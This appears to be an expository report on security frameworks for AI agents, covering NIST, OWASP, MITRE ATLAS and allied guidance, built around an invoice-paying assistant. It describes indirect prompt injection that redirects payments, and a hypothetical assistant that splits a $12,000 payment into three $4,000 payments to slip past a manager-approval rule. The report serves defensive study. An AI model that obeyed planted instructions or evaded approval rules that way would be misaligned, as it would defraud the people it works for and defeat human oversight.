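# Security frameworks for AI agents: standards, test methods and whether agreement waits for a major incident

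## AI agents, the ways they fail, and what a security standard does

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. Besides answering questions about an invoice, as a chatbot can, an agent can open the invoice, check it against an order and pay it. To do such tasks, it reads material that strangers wrote, such as emails and web pages, and acts with the accounts and permissions of the person or organisation it works for. An attacker who influences what an agent reads may therefore be able to redirect what it does. An agent can also take harmful actions that nobody asked for.

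Government agencies, standards bodies and AI companies have responded with lists of threats, catalogues of safeguards, tests and some laws. Many of these documents are voluntary, and agreement on them is uneven. Some people think firm norms will arrive only after a serious incident. Assessing that view requires clear definitions, because "incident" has at least two official meanings in this field and people use "standard" loosely for many kinds of documents.

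### The parts of an agent

The definition of an agent is still unsettled, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a June 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. Official descriptions still overlap considerably. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes much of the security guidance that American organisations use, asked the public for evidence on agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools and some discretion in using them. Larger systems contain several sub-agents and software to coordinate them. NIST asked only about systems that can cause lasting changes outside themselves, which excluded ordinary chatbots.

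For security purposes, an agent can be divided into five parts. The model takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox on its own. The scaffold (the Forum calls it a "harness") is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Tools are functions the scaffold can run, such as a mailbox search or a bank transfer. Memory is whatever the scaffold stores and later feeds back to the model; some of it disappears when the task ends and some persists for months. Permissions determine which files and accounts the agent can access with its credentials, and which actions it can take.

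A small company might have an AI office assistant that can read the accounts mailbox, look up purchase orders and pay invoices. A clerk asks it to pay the supplier invoices that came in this week. The scaffold assembles one long text from the company's standing instructions, the clerk's request, a description of each tool and any relevant notes from memory, and sends it to the model. The model returns a request to search the mailbox. The scaffold checks that the assistant has permission, runs the search, adds the emails to the text and sends it back to the model. The model may then return a request to look up an order, and later a request to pay. The loop ends when the model produces a report for the clerk instead of another tool request.

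The model in this loop only produces text, and ordinary software with access to the bank account carries out the request or refuses it. The Frontier Model Forum bases its account of agent security on this division. Failures in the model and the harness are probabilistic and hard to predict, whereas limits on tools and on the surrounding computer system can be deterministic, meaning they hold whatever text the model produces. A bad request from the model could empty the bank account if the payment tool accepts any account number, but it does limited harm if the tool accepts only accounts already on the supplier list.

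### When an attacker supplies the instructions

Indirect prompt injection plants instructions in data an agent reads, in order to make the agent act against its user. NIST also calls this agent hijacking. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces the weakness to the way current agents combine the developer's trusted instructions and untrusted data in a single text.

In the invoice example, an email that appears to come from a supplier contains the invoice and a passage telling the assistant to pay a different account. The scaffold adds the whole email to the model's input. If the model treats the passage as part of its task, its next tool request will be to pay the attacker. This can happen after an ordinary request from the clerk and without the attacker logging in to anything.

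In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable and that designers should limit the damage a misdirected model can do. He compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the data can never run. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. His conclusion is a hedged judgement about present models, but the evidence so far supports it. In the contest described in NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, participants found at least one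 working attack against each of 13 leading models.

"Confused deputy" is security engineers' term for a trusted program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives a hypothetical case similar to that of the invoice assistant. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to approve payments. Because the actions run under a trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate and the organisation notices late. The small company would have the same trouble, because its bank record would show an authorised assistant paying an invoice.

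David C fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. By his account, researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and the problem became rare on websites after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. If he is right, good practice followed years of accumulated breaches rather than a single major incident.

### When there is no attacker

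An agent can also do damage when nobody has tampered with anything. NIST treats this as a security risk separate from attacks and planted backdoors, noting that an uncompromised model may still threaten a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability by pursuing the wrong objective. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that is told to keep a system running as much as possible and disables security updates because they require a restart. Researchers use the term specification gaming for cases like this, where an agent meets the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

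Suppose the small company requires a manager's approval for any payment above $5,000. The clerk asks the assistant to clear all overdue invoices by Friday, while the manager is on holiday. One invoice is for $12,000, so the assistant sends three payments of $4,000. It has technical permission to make each payment, and the supplier receives the right amount. But the assistant has bypassed the approval rule, and the company may not find out until an assistant does the same with an invoice that a manager would have refused.

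### Control incidents and near misses

In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) officially named and defined this kind of failure. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) also sets out ten voluntary practices for handling such events. US agencies have used "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "AI" since an executive order of 29 September 2026, so an "SI agent" here is an AI agent. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they say the practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents.

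They define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has imposed, explicitly or implicitly, to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. The event can occur during development, evaluation or ordinary use, and it counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the organisation. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

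Nobody at the small company wrote a rule against splitting invoices, but the approval threshold plainly implies one, so the three payments breach an implicit limit. Whether they are "significant" is less clear, because the agencies set no threshold for significance and leave severity scores to future work. Two companies could therefore count the same event differently.

The agencies call an action "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. They therefore treat the results of a prompt injection, or of a backdoor deliberately built into a model, as instructed actions, because an attacker gave the instruction. They state this in a footnote with little argument, but the likely reason is practical. After a hijacking, incident responders have an adversary to identify and a route of entry to close, and they have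 long experience of both. When the assistant splits a payment by itself, the company has to look for the cause in the model, its instructions and its limits. At a workshop in May 2026, NIST had already proposed dividing its own work this way, with one project on cyberattacks against AI and another on misuse and malfunction.

The boundary between the two kinds of event is not always clear. The footnote says only that injected actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident, so it does not settle how to classify an agent that starts from a planted instruction and then goes well beyond it. A company that discovers a strange payment will not know which kind of event it has until someone has reviewed what the agent read.

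An ordinary cybersecurity incident, in the long-standing federal definition, is an event that jeopardises information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates the law or an organisation's security or acceptable-use policies. NIST, NSA and CISA put the contrast in terms of direction. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without instruction. A control incident can also fall outside computing altogether; the agencies mention unauthorised movements of machinery and unauthorised financial transactions. Applied to the invoice assistant, the definitions sort cases roughly like this:

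| Event | Who directed it | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in an email redirects a payment to an attacker | An attacker | No | Yes |
| The assistant splits a payment and so avoids the approval rule | Nobody | Yes, if significant | Only if the approval rule counts as a security or acceptable-use policy |
| The assistant breaks into a supplier's portal to fetch a missing invoice | Nobody | Yes | Yes, at the supplier |
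| The assistant drafts split payments and the clerk deletes them in time | Nobody | No, a near miss | Probably not |

Anyone counting incidents to see whether they changed policy has to decide which column to count.

### The kinds of document

"Framework" is used loosely for any organised set of threats, principles or controls, whether or not a standards body has approved it. Documents called frameworks serve quite different purposes.

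A threat list describes what can go wrong. One example is the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from a non-profit community of software-security practitioners. A control catalogue lists safeguards for an organisation to choose from. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is the best-known American catalogue, and it covers information systems in general rather than agents specifically. A protocol specification defines how programs exchange messages. For example, the Model Context Protocol is an open protocol that agents use to connect to tools and data. A product can follow a protocol exactly and still be insecure, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that the protection such protocols offer depends on how carefully developers implement them.

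A management-system standard applies to an organisation rather than its products. ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, requires a company to assess its risks, assign responsibility and review the results. A certificate is evidence that the company has such a process, but only indirect evidence about any one invoice assistant. A test method sets out a task, a set of attempts and a way to score them. NIST used AgentDojo, a test method from researchers at ETH Zurich. It gives an agent a legitimate task in a simulated workplace or bank, plants an attack in the data and records whether the agent carries out the attacker's task. A law creates duties and sets consequences for breaking them.

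Real documents often mix these types. The six-agency guidance of May 2026 contains a list of risks, a long set of controls and advice on testing, but it is not legally binding.

### From a named threat to an obligation

Ideally, the documents would fit together as follows for the invoice assistant. A threat list includes the risk that text in an incoming email could redirect a payment. A catalogue supplies a control, such as human confirmation before any payment to a new account. A test method plants instructions in a mock mailbox and measures how often a payment goes to the wrong account with the control on. In a conformity assessment, the company itself or an outside body checks that the control is in place and that the test results meet the required level. A law or contract requires the company to pass the assessment.

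People can agree at one link without agreeing at the next, and agreement is widest at the first. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the replies to NIST's January notice and found wide agreement that agents present novel security threats. Respondents also largely agreed that established security principles still apply but need adaptation. The replies may overstate agreement, since the respondents chose to reply and NIST had asked them what "unique" threats agents face, which suggests that such threats exist. Still, the six agencies and the industry's forum describe much the same dangers.

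The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that many agent security problems lack standardised benchmarks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that existing evaluations can give different results after minor changes of wording and only partly reflect real use, and that these gaps make reliable validation "nearly impossible". This weakens every later step that depends on testing. An assessor can confirm that the small company switched on payment confirmation, but cannot say with much confidence how well the assistant resists attack if the profession has not agreed how to measure it. A legislature could still require "appropriate security", but companies would have no shared way of showing that they had met the requirement.

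### Guidance, consensus standards and binding rules

Published guidance, such as the October 2026 practices, rests on the authority of whoever issues it. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) called these practices the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the closed environments where developers test models, and noted that they are voluntary. An agency can publish guidance quickly because it does not need the consent of the companies that will read it.

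A consensus standard needs approval from more people. A recognised body such as ISO or ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, circulates drafts, takes comments and objections from its members and approves a text under its own rules. The procedure is slow, but it produces a standard that many of the organisations that will use it have agreed to. Approval does not make the standard compulsory. David C aligns his advice on prompt injection with one such document, ETSI's baseline security requirements for AI models and systems.

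A binding rule is one that a court, regulator or contracting party can enforce. The same institution may issue both binding and voluntary documents, so its name is not a reliable sign of which kind a document is. NIST publishes voluntary practices for AI developers, but under a 2014 federal law it also develops minimum security requirements for the government's own information systems, other than national security systems. A voluntary text can also become binding without any change to its wording. If a large retailer wrote ETSI's requirements into its contracts, every supplier that used an invoice assistant to deal with that retailer would have to meet them. They would remain voluntary for suppliers without such a contract.

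## Lists of threats to agents and how much they cover

Threat lists attract wide agreement partly because accepting one commits people to very little. The small company with the invoice assistant can accept that text in an email might redirect a payment without changing how it pays suppliers.

Editors compile a threat list from published research, reported incidents and practitioners' experience. They merge overlapping threats, define those that remain, and then rank them or arrange them in a hierarchy. While a system is still being designed, a security team typically goes through the list and asks whether each threat could arise there and what would stop it, a process called threat modelling. Testers take attack scenarios from the same list, and documents such as NIST's control overlays supply the safeguards.

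Organisations also build on one another's lists. In its *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, FINOS, the finance industry's open-source foundation, links six of OWASP's ten agentic categories to its own governance framework. There are now enough lists that OWASP maintains a "crosswalk" between them and outside frameworks. It covers 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists, according to OWASP's *Resources Library*.

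### OWASP's ten categories for agents

OWASP released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, project leaders Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario say that the list had hundreds of contributors and a review board that included specialists from NIST, Microsoft, Amazon and the Alan Turing Institute. The categories are coded ASI01 to ASI10, and most correspond to one part of an agent.

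Two entries concern the goal the model pursues. In Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do, as the attacker does to the invoice assistant by planting a passage in an email. Rogue Agents (ASI10) covers agents that depart from their purpose, hide what they are doing or act on their own initiative.

Three more threats involve tools. Tool Misuse (ASI02) means using a legitimate tool for a harmful end, such as if the assistant emailed supplier contracts to a stranger. Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05) would matter if the company let the assistant write small programs to reconcile its accounts, since someone might get it to run their own program. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04) are weaknesses in third-party components, including tools the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol.

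Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) concerns permissions. The assistant would be exposed to it if the company had given it the finance director's login to save time. Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) concerns what the scaffold stores. A false note that a supplier has changed banks could stay in memory for weeks before it affects a payment.

The remaining categories concern an agent's interactions with other agents, systems and people. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07) arises when agents accept messages without checking who sent them. In Cascading Failures (ASI08), one fault spreads through several automated systems. For example, a purchasing agent misreads a quantity, the invoice assistant pays for the wrong amount, and a warehouse agent makes room for the unneeded goods. In Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09), the manager may approve a bad payment because the assistant's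 explanation is fluent and confident.

OWASP attaches a design principle to the list called "least agency", which the security company Aikido summarises as granting an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The older principle of least privilege limits which accounts and files a program can reach, and least agency also limits how much the program may decide by itself. The invoice assistant, for example, needs access to the payment system, so least privilege would still allow it. Under least agency, the company can have the assistant prepare payments for the clerk to release.

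Sotiropoulos and colleagues present the list as a response to real incidents and reject the idea that the risks are theoretical. Their post only partly supports this. They name a case for six of the ten categories. For identity abuse they mention leaked credentials without naming a case, and they give no example for the two multi-agent categories or the one on human trust. Some of the named cases were also demonstrations. EchoLeak, the example for goal hijacking, was a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed with no known harm to customers. The list is a modest counterexample to the view that agreement waits for a disaster. Several hundred practitioners settled on it largely from research findings, near misses and small failures, although they agreed only on names for the dangers.

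### What changed in the 2026 list for language-model applications

OWASP also has an older list, the Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications, whose August 2026 edition distinguishes it from the agentic list. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the older list treats the model as a component inside an application, while the agentic list treats it as an actor with tools and memory. A company with an invoice assistant therefore needs both lists.

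Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, the editors also gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. They gave the practitioners' vote three quarters of the weight and the incident data one quarter.

| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 |
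| Excessive Agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply Chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded Consumption (runaway use and cost) | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden Context Exposure (formerly System Prompt Leakage) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (flaws in the stores a model searches) | 8 | 9 |
| Improper Output Handling (passing a model's output on unchecked) | 5 | 10 |

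Excessive Agency rose because of both the vote and the incidents. The term means that an application can do damage, with or without an attacker, when the model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* lists the causes as too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy.

The most informative differences between the vote and the incident counts concerned two other entries. One was prompt injection, which would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's editors attribute this to a "defense effect", meaning that teams work hard against injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. Invicti takes the low count as proof that the defences work, which seems too strong. In the contest NIST described, attackers got through to all 13 models,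 so any protection must come largely from the software around the model or from attackers' lack of interest. The databases may also miss these attacks, because they mainly record flaws in products, and a company whose assistant pays the wrong account after reading an email may have no such flaw to report.

Misinformation showed the opposite pattern. Practitioners voted it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record, the widest gap on the list. A chatbot's wrong answer misleads a reader, who may notice, but an agent can act on the error, for example by making a payment against an order that does not exist. Misinformation placed only seventh because the vote counted three times as much as the incident record. The editors had reasons for trusting experts over one year of patchy records, but the experts are hardly disinterested. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security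 problems*, points out that Steve Wilson, who co-led the project, is an executive at a security company. People who work on stopping attackers may well underrate failures that don't involve an attacker.

### Adversary behaviour in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, organises its ATLAS catalogue around what an adversary does. It modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its earlier catalogue of how computer intruders behave. A "tactic" is the adversary's immediate aim, such as getting into a system or getting data out, and a "technique" is a way of achieving that aim. An analyst can describe an attack as a sequence of techniques under successive tactics. This records the order of events, which a ranked list does not, and shows defenders several points at which they could have stopped the attack.

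MITRE built ATLAS before agents were common. In October 2025, MITRE and the security company Zenity added attack techniques specific to agents, including poisoning an agent's memory and using its own tools to send data out. *MITRE ATLAS Threat Modeling*, a page by the consultancy Data Science & Engineering Experts, recommends ATLAS as a shared vocabulary but says teams still have to extend it to tool-using and multi-agent systems.

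### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

The March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It does not rank them, and it has only a brief section on agents.

Its successor, a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), focuses on attacks on agentic systems (NIST, 2026). The draft keeps the hierarchy and moves it into a new NIST series as SP 2400-102. It also adds a separate index of agentic attacks, so that other documents can cite a single entry precisely (NIST, 2026). The draft appeared on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. NIST intends the terms to inform later standards and practice guides, but they are still proposals, and the definitions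 may change after the comment period.

### The invoice example under each scheme

An attacker's email can make the invoice assistant redirect a payment. The assistant can also bypass the approval rule with no attacker involved, by splitting a payment. The schemes would sort these two cases roughly as follows.

| Scheme | Email redirects the payment | Assistant splits the payment |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP agentic list | Agent Goal Hijack, then Tool Misuse | Rogue Agents, on a broad reading |
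| OWASP language-model list | Prompt Injection, with Excessive Agency behind the damage | Excessive Agency |
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, then use of the payment tool, ending in financial harm | No natural place, since there is no adversary |
| NIST taxonomy | Indirect prompt injection during deployment, against the system's integrity | No natural place, since there is no attacker |

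All four lists have a clear place for the redirected payment and would lead the company to similar precautions, but they differ on where the event begins and ends. Even with a single list, two analysts could classify the same event differently. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* gives an example under Tool Misuse in which someone tricks an invoice-processing agent into emailing sensitive documents. Another analyst could reasonably call it Agent Goal Hijack. Two companies' incident counts by category would then be hard to compare, even if both used OWASP's codes.

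The split payment is harder to classify. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe Rogue Agents in terms of misalignment and self-directed action, and their example is an agent on the Replit coding platform that did damage without an attacker. But Auth0, which sells identity software, defines the category as "compromised agents that deviate from their intended scope", and Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* refers to "compromised or malicious" agents. The invoice assistant was neither compromised nor malicious, so it falls outside the vendors' definitions. The October 2026 definitions from NIST, NSA and CISA fit it better, because they count an event as a control incident only if no adversary directed the action. A security team that relied only on ATLAS or the NIST taxonomy could overlook this kind of failure, because both describe attacks.

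The agreement about the redirected payment is also not fully independent, because the schemes share contributors. Apostol Vassilev of NIST, first author of the 2025 taxonomy, and his co-author Hyrum Anderson both sat on OWASP's review board. So did the chief technology officer of Zenity, which worked on ATLAS. This overlap helps the schemes share a vocabulary, but it may also give several of them the same blind spots.

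### Scoring 16 frameworks against 193 threats

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) tries to measure those blind spots. The study, a response to NIST's January request for information, covers systems in which several agents share memory, pass tasks to one another and use tools on one another's behalf.

They wrote a technical description of such systems in 86 chapters, then had a generative AI model go through it component by component and propose threats. The model produced about 1,700 candidates, which they organised into 193 main items in nine categories: the way agents are tied to their tools, data leaks, injected instructions, doubts about who or what an agent is dealing with, poisoned memory, non-determinism, misplaced trust, gaps in timing and monitoring, and workflow design. They scored each of 16 frameworks from 1 to 3 on every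 item, 3,088 scores in all, and counted an item as covered if it scored 2 or 3.

OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, the project behind the agentic Top 10, covered the most items, 126 of the 193 (65.3%). A toolkit for responsible generative AI from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and a research framework called ATFAA-SHIELD tied for second, with 120 items each (62.2%). OWASP had the best coverage of the design phase, and the Defense Department's toolkit had the best coverage of development and operation. Five items had no coverage in any framework.

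Across all the frameworks, non-determinism had the lowest mean score, 1.231. Non-determinism is the tendency of an agent to act differently on the same input, so a company may not be able to predict an agent's later behavior from a test it passes today. Data leakage had the next lowest mean, 1.340. Since the lowest possible score is 1, at most 23% of the scores for non-determinism and at most 34% of those for data leakage were 2 or more.

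The abstract also states that no framework "achieves majority coverage of any single category". Taken literally, this contradicts OWASP's 65.3%. An overall percentage is a weighted average of the category percentages, so OWASP must have covered at least 65.3% of the items in at least one category. The authors probably had a stricter test in mind. They may have counted only items with the top score of 3, which OWASP earned on 28 items (14.5%), and the claim would then be plausible. Or they may have meant an average score of 2, which the abstract calls the expected minimum. OWASP's average is about 1.80, because every item earns one point, 65.3% earn a second and 14.5% earn a third (1 + 0.653 + 0.145). That is below 2, though the average in some category could be higher. On either reading, most of the items counted in the 65.3% are only partly treated.

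### How far to trust the scores

The low scores are partly due to the method. Nguyen and colleagues told the model to explain why each threat differed from the single-model risks that NIST and others had already documented. This was a sensible way to avoid repetition, but it also excluded many of the threats that existing frameworks cover well. The small company has only one assistant, so the scores are not good evidence that OWASP's work misses a third of its risks.

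The threat list needed more checking than it received. The abstract refers to validation by "domain experts", but the method section describes an initial review by one professional with a certificate from Nvidia. Some entries are hard to justify as security threats. One describes customer-service agents whose manner changes during a conversation because annotators in different regions supplied their training data. This might annoy a customer, but a framework that leaves it out is not obviously worse. The paper also shows smaller signs of haste. The introduction names six frameworks and "thirteen additional" ones, which makes 19 instead of 16, and the literature survey meant to test each threat against published evidence was still under way.

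A second team of scorers could therefore easily reverse OWASP's lead, which is only six items out of 193. Other work supports the broader finding that frameworks made for agents cover agents better than general ones but still leave gaps. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a comparison by AI auditors, found that ten or more frameworks closely matched the categories for bias, privacy and security, but only purpose-built frameworks such as OWASP's gave agentic AI strong coverage. An earlier critique, *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025), found that OWASP's own guidance on multi-agent systems had no entry for harm that arises only when individually safe agents work together, or for an agent becoming confused when it has to use material from several others with different roles.

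MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, has drafted a catalogue of 25 privacy risks from agents in five domains, with a six-stage chain for grading incidents (Rijo, 2026, *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents*). It aims to have benchmarks based on the draft in 2027. The planned benchmarks matter more than the length of the list because they could show whether a product actually leaks private data.

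Nguyen and colleagues' scores cannot show that, because they measure what frameworks contain, not what happens when someone applies them. For example, their catalogue includes approval fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests begin to approve them without reading. A framework could earn full marks for telling the small company to have a manager confirm every large payment, even if the manager then approved the payments without checking them.

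## Security controls and official guidance for agents

The small company remains exposed to an email that could redirect a payment until somebody changes what its invoice assistant can do. Organisations already have long catalogues of security controls, and most official bodies think these should be adapted for agents rather than replaced with something new. In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners argue that organisations should secure AI systems within the cybersecurity frameworks they already use, because these systems run on ordinary hardware, software and networks. But NIST, which owns the best-known catalogue, has yet to publish a draft adaptation for agents.

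### What an overlay adds to a catalogue

Each control in NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53, has a code, such as AC-06 for least privilege. Many controls include values for the organisation to set, such as how often it will scan for vulnerabilities. NIST calls these values organisation-defined parameters. A companion document, SP 800-53B, groups the controls into baselines, which are starter sets for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems.

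An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, its writers can select controls, change their wording, add guidance on applying them and fill in the blanks they contain. NIST hopes that overlays will build consensus by giving organisations with similar systems a starting set of controls that most of them accept. Overlays are optional, and NIST invites organisations to use as much or as little of them as they find useful.

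The most detailed overlay so far is for predictive AI, which uses past data to forecast outcomes such as which machine will break down or which job applicant will do well. NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of this overlay in January. The outline matches attacks in NIST's taxonomy to controls in the catalogue, lists which controls an organisation should already have, and tailors the controls to the use case.

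The drafters explain that least privilege covers non-human identities, including AI agents. They suggest giving each automated service its own identity, with access only to particular data and computing resources. For vulnerability scanning (RA-05), they propose scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and "at organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment", which still leaves each organization to decide how often to scan.

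The outline includes 11 controls as worked examples, six of which go beyond the moderate baseline. NIST wrote new explanatory guidance for all 11 but proposed a parameter only for the scanning control, and it did not change the wording of any requirement. The final overlay may differ, since NIST called the examples illustrative and listed 48 more controls for possible inclusion. On this evidence, an overlay mostly selects and explains controls, and sets few parameter values.

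The same method could miss failures such as the split payment, because it starts from a taxonomy of attacks. The drafters would need to start from control incidents as well. Hamin's November 2026 draft would be a better starting point for attacks on agents than the 2025 taxonomy, which the project still cites.

Some of NIST's guidance on predictive AI would be misleading if NIST copied it into a volume on agents. To detect unauthorised commands, the guidance recommends checking incoming data for system commands, much as programmers identify SQL injection. This is reasonable for sensor readings, but David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against the comparison with SQL injection for language models. A request to use a new bank account looks much the same whether a supplier or an attacker wrote it.

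NIST also assumes that the organisation already runs a cybersecurity programme and has implemented the moderate baseline. A federal department may well have done so, but a small company almost certainly has not, so an overlay would add to controls it doesn't have. NIST has said it will revisit the assumption.

### Five use cases and no agent overlay

NIST (2025) released the concept paper for the project on 14 August 2025, under the name Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. It proposed five use cases:

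- generative AI, such as a chat assistant
- predictive AI
- a single AI agent
- several agents working together
- security controls for AI developers

The single-agent case is similar to the invoice assistant. ExecutiveGov reports that the concept paper's example is an "enterprise copilot" that creates calendar entries and streamlines office work.

NIST first hoped to publish a draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. Instead, it issued the January outline and moved the first drafts to the quarter ending in June 2026. The January plan put agents last in a series of five reports, with both agent use cases in one volume, NISTIR 8605D. In slides presented in May, NIST (2026) still placed that volume last.

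In May, Victoria Pillitteri, who manages NIST's security engineering and risk management group, gave new dates. She expected the predictive draft in the summer and the agent draft in late summer or early fall, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). NIST planned to finish the guidance by 2027.

In December 2026, sixteen months after the concept paper, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed no agent overlay. It listed the concept paper, the January outline and a change of name, but no public draft of any of the five overlays.

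NIST does not need companies' consent to publish an overlay, so disagreement among them cannot fully explain this delay. Resources may be part of the reason, since NIST made finishing in 2027 conditional on them. AI also changes faster than NIST can write standards, as Pillitteri acknowledged. She planned to release drafts one at a time so that each could benefit from the last. That is sensible, but NIST put agents last, so the organisations now deploying them have to wait longest.

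### The change from "AI" to "SI"

On 20 October NIST renamed COSAiS as Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, or COSIS. The new name came from the September executive order on terminology, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". The five use cases stayed the same, and NIST did not change its earlier publications, so anyone searching for its work on agents has to try both the old and new terms.

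The agencies' centres changed names too. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which leads much of its work on agents, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The October incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA use the new name and also mention the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center.

NIST's use of "superintelligence" includes software that screens job applications, whereas outside government the word usually means AI far more capable than people. SP 800-53 also already uses SI for its System and Information Integrity family of controls, so an overlay could recommend control SI-04 (system monitoring) for an "SI system", using SI in two senses.

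### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

While the overlays adapt existing controls, NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative is about new standards. CAISI launched it in February 2026 with three pillars, which ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists:

- helping industry develop agent standards, and US leadership in international standards bodies
- supporting open-source protocols for agents that a community develops and maintains
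- research on agent security and identity

NIST's announcement says it aims to foster "industry-led technical standards and protocols", and its part in the first pillar includes holding technical meetings and analysing gaps. Besides security, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* mentions the goals of wide adoption, agents that work smoothly with one another, and American dominance of the technology. Companies have commercial reasons to agree on how agents connect, which may speed that part of the work, but weaker reasons to agree on controls that make their products slower or more expensive.

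NIST sought views on AI agents in three ways in early 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). A request for information, issued in January before the initiative's launch, covered threats, human oversight, secure development, and monitoring and incident response, with replies due by 9 March. CAISI planned listening sessions in April on barriers to AI adoption in finance, health care and education. A NIST cybersecurity centre took comments on a concept paper about agent identity until 2 April. Pillsbury advised financial institutions to take part early because NIST's voluntary frameworks often influence what regulators and buyers later expect. A law firm has an interest in giving that advice, but NIST's earlier frameworks have had this kind of influence.

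At the launch, NIST promised research and guidelines "in the months ahead". It has since published several documents on agents, though not all under the initiative's name. Riggs and colleagues summarised the replies to the request for information, and the incident practices appeared in October. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a NIST series on agent identity, appeared later that month. Hamin's draft taxonomy followed in November. These documents help people describe threats, manage agents' identities and prepare for incidents, but none is a technical standard for agents or a set of controls for organisations that use them.

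### The allied agencies' guidance

Organisations that want official controls for agents can already use *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that CISA (2026) and its partners in five countries released on 1 May. It is voluntary and is meant for government, critical infrastructure and industry. Separate parts cover designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, and each names the developers, vendors or operators who should read it.

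The most restrictive advice, given in the introduction, is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published its edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), in July with the same restriction.

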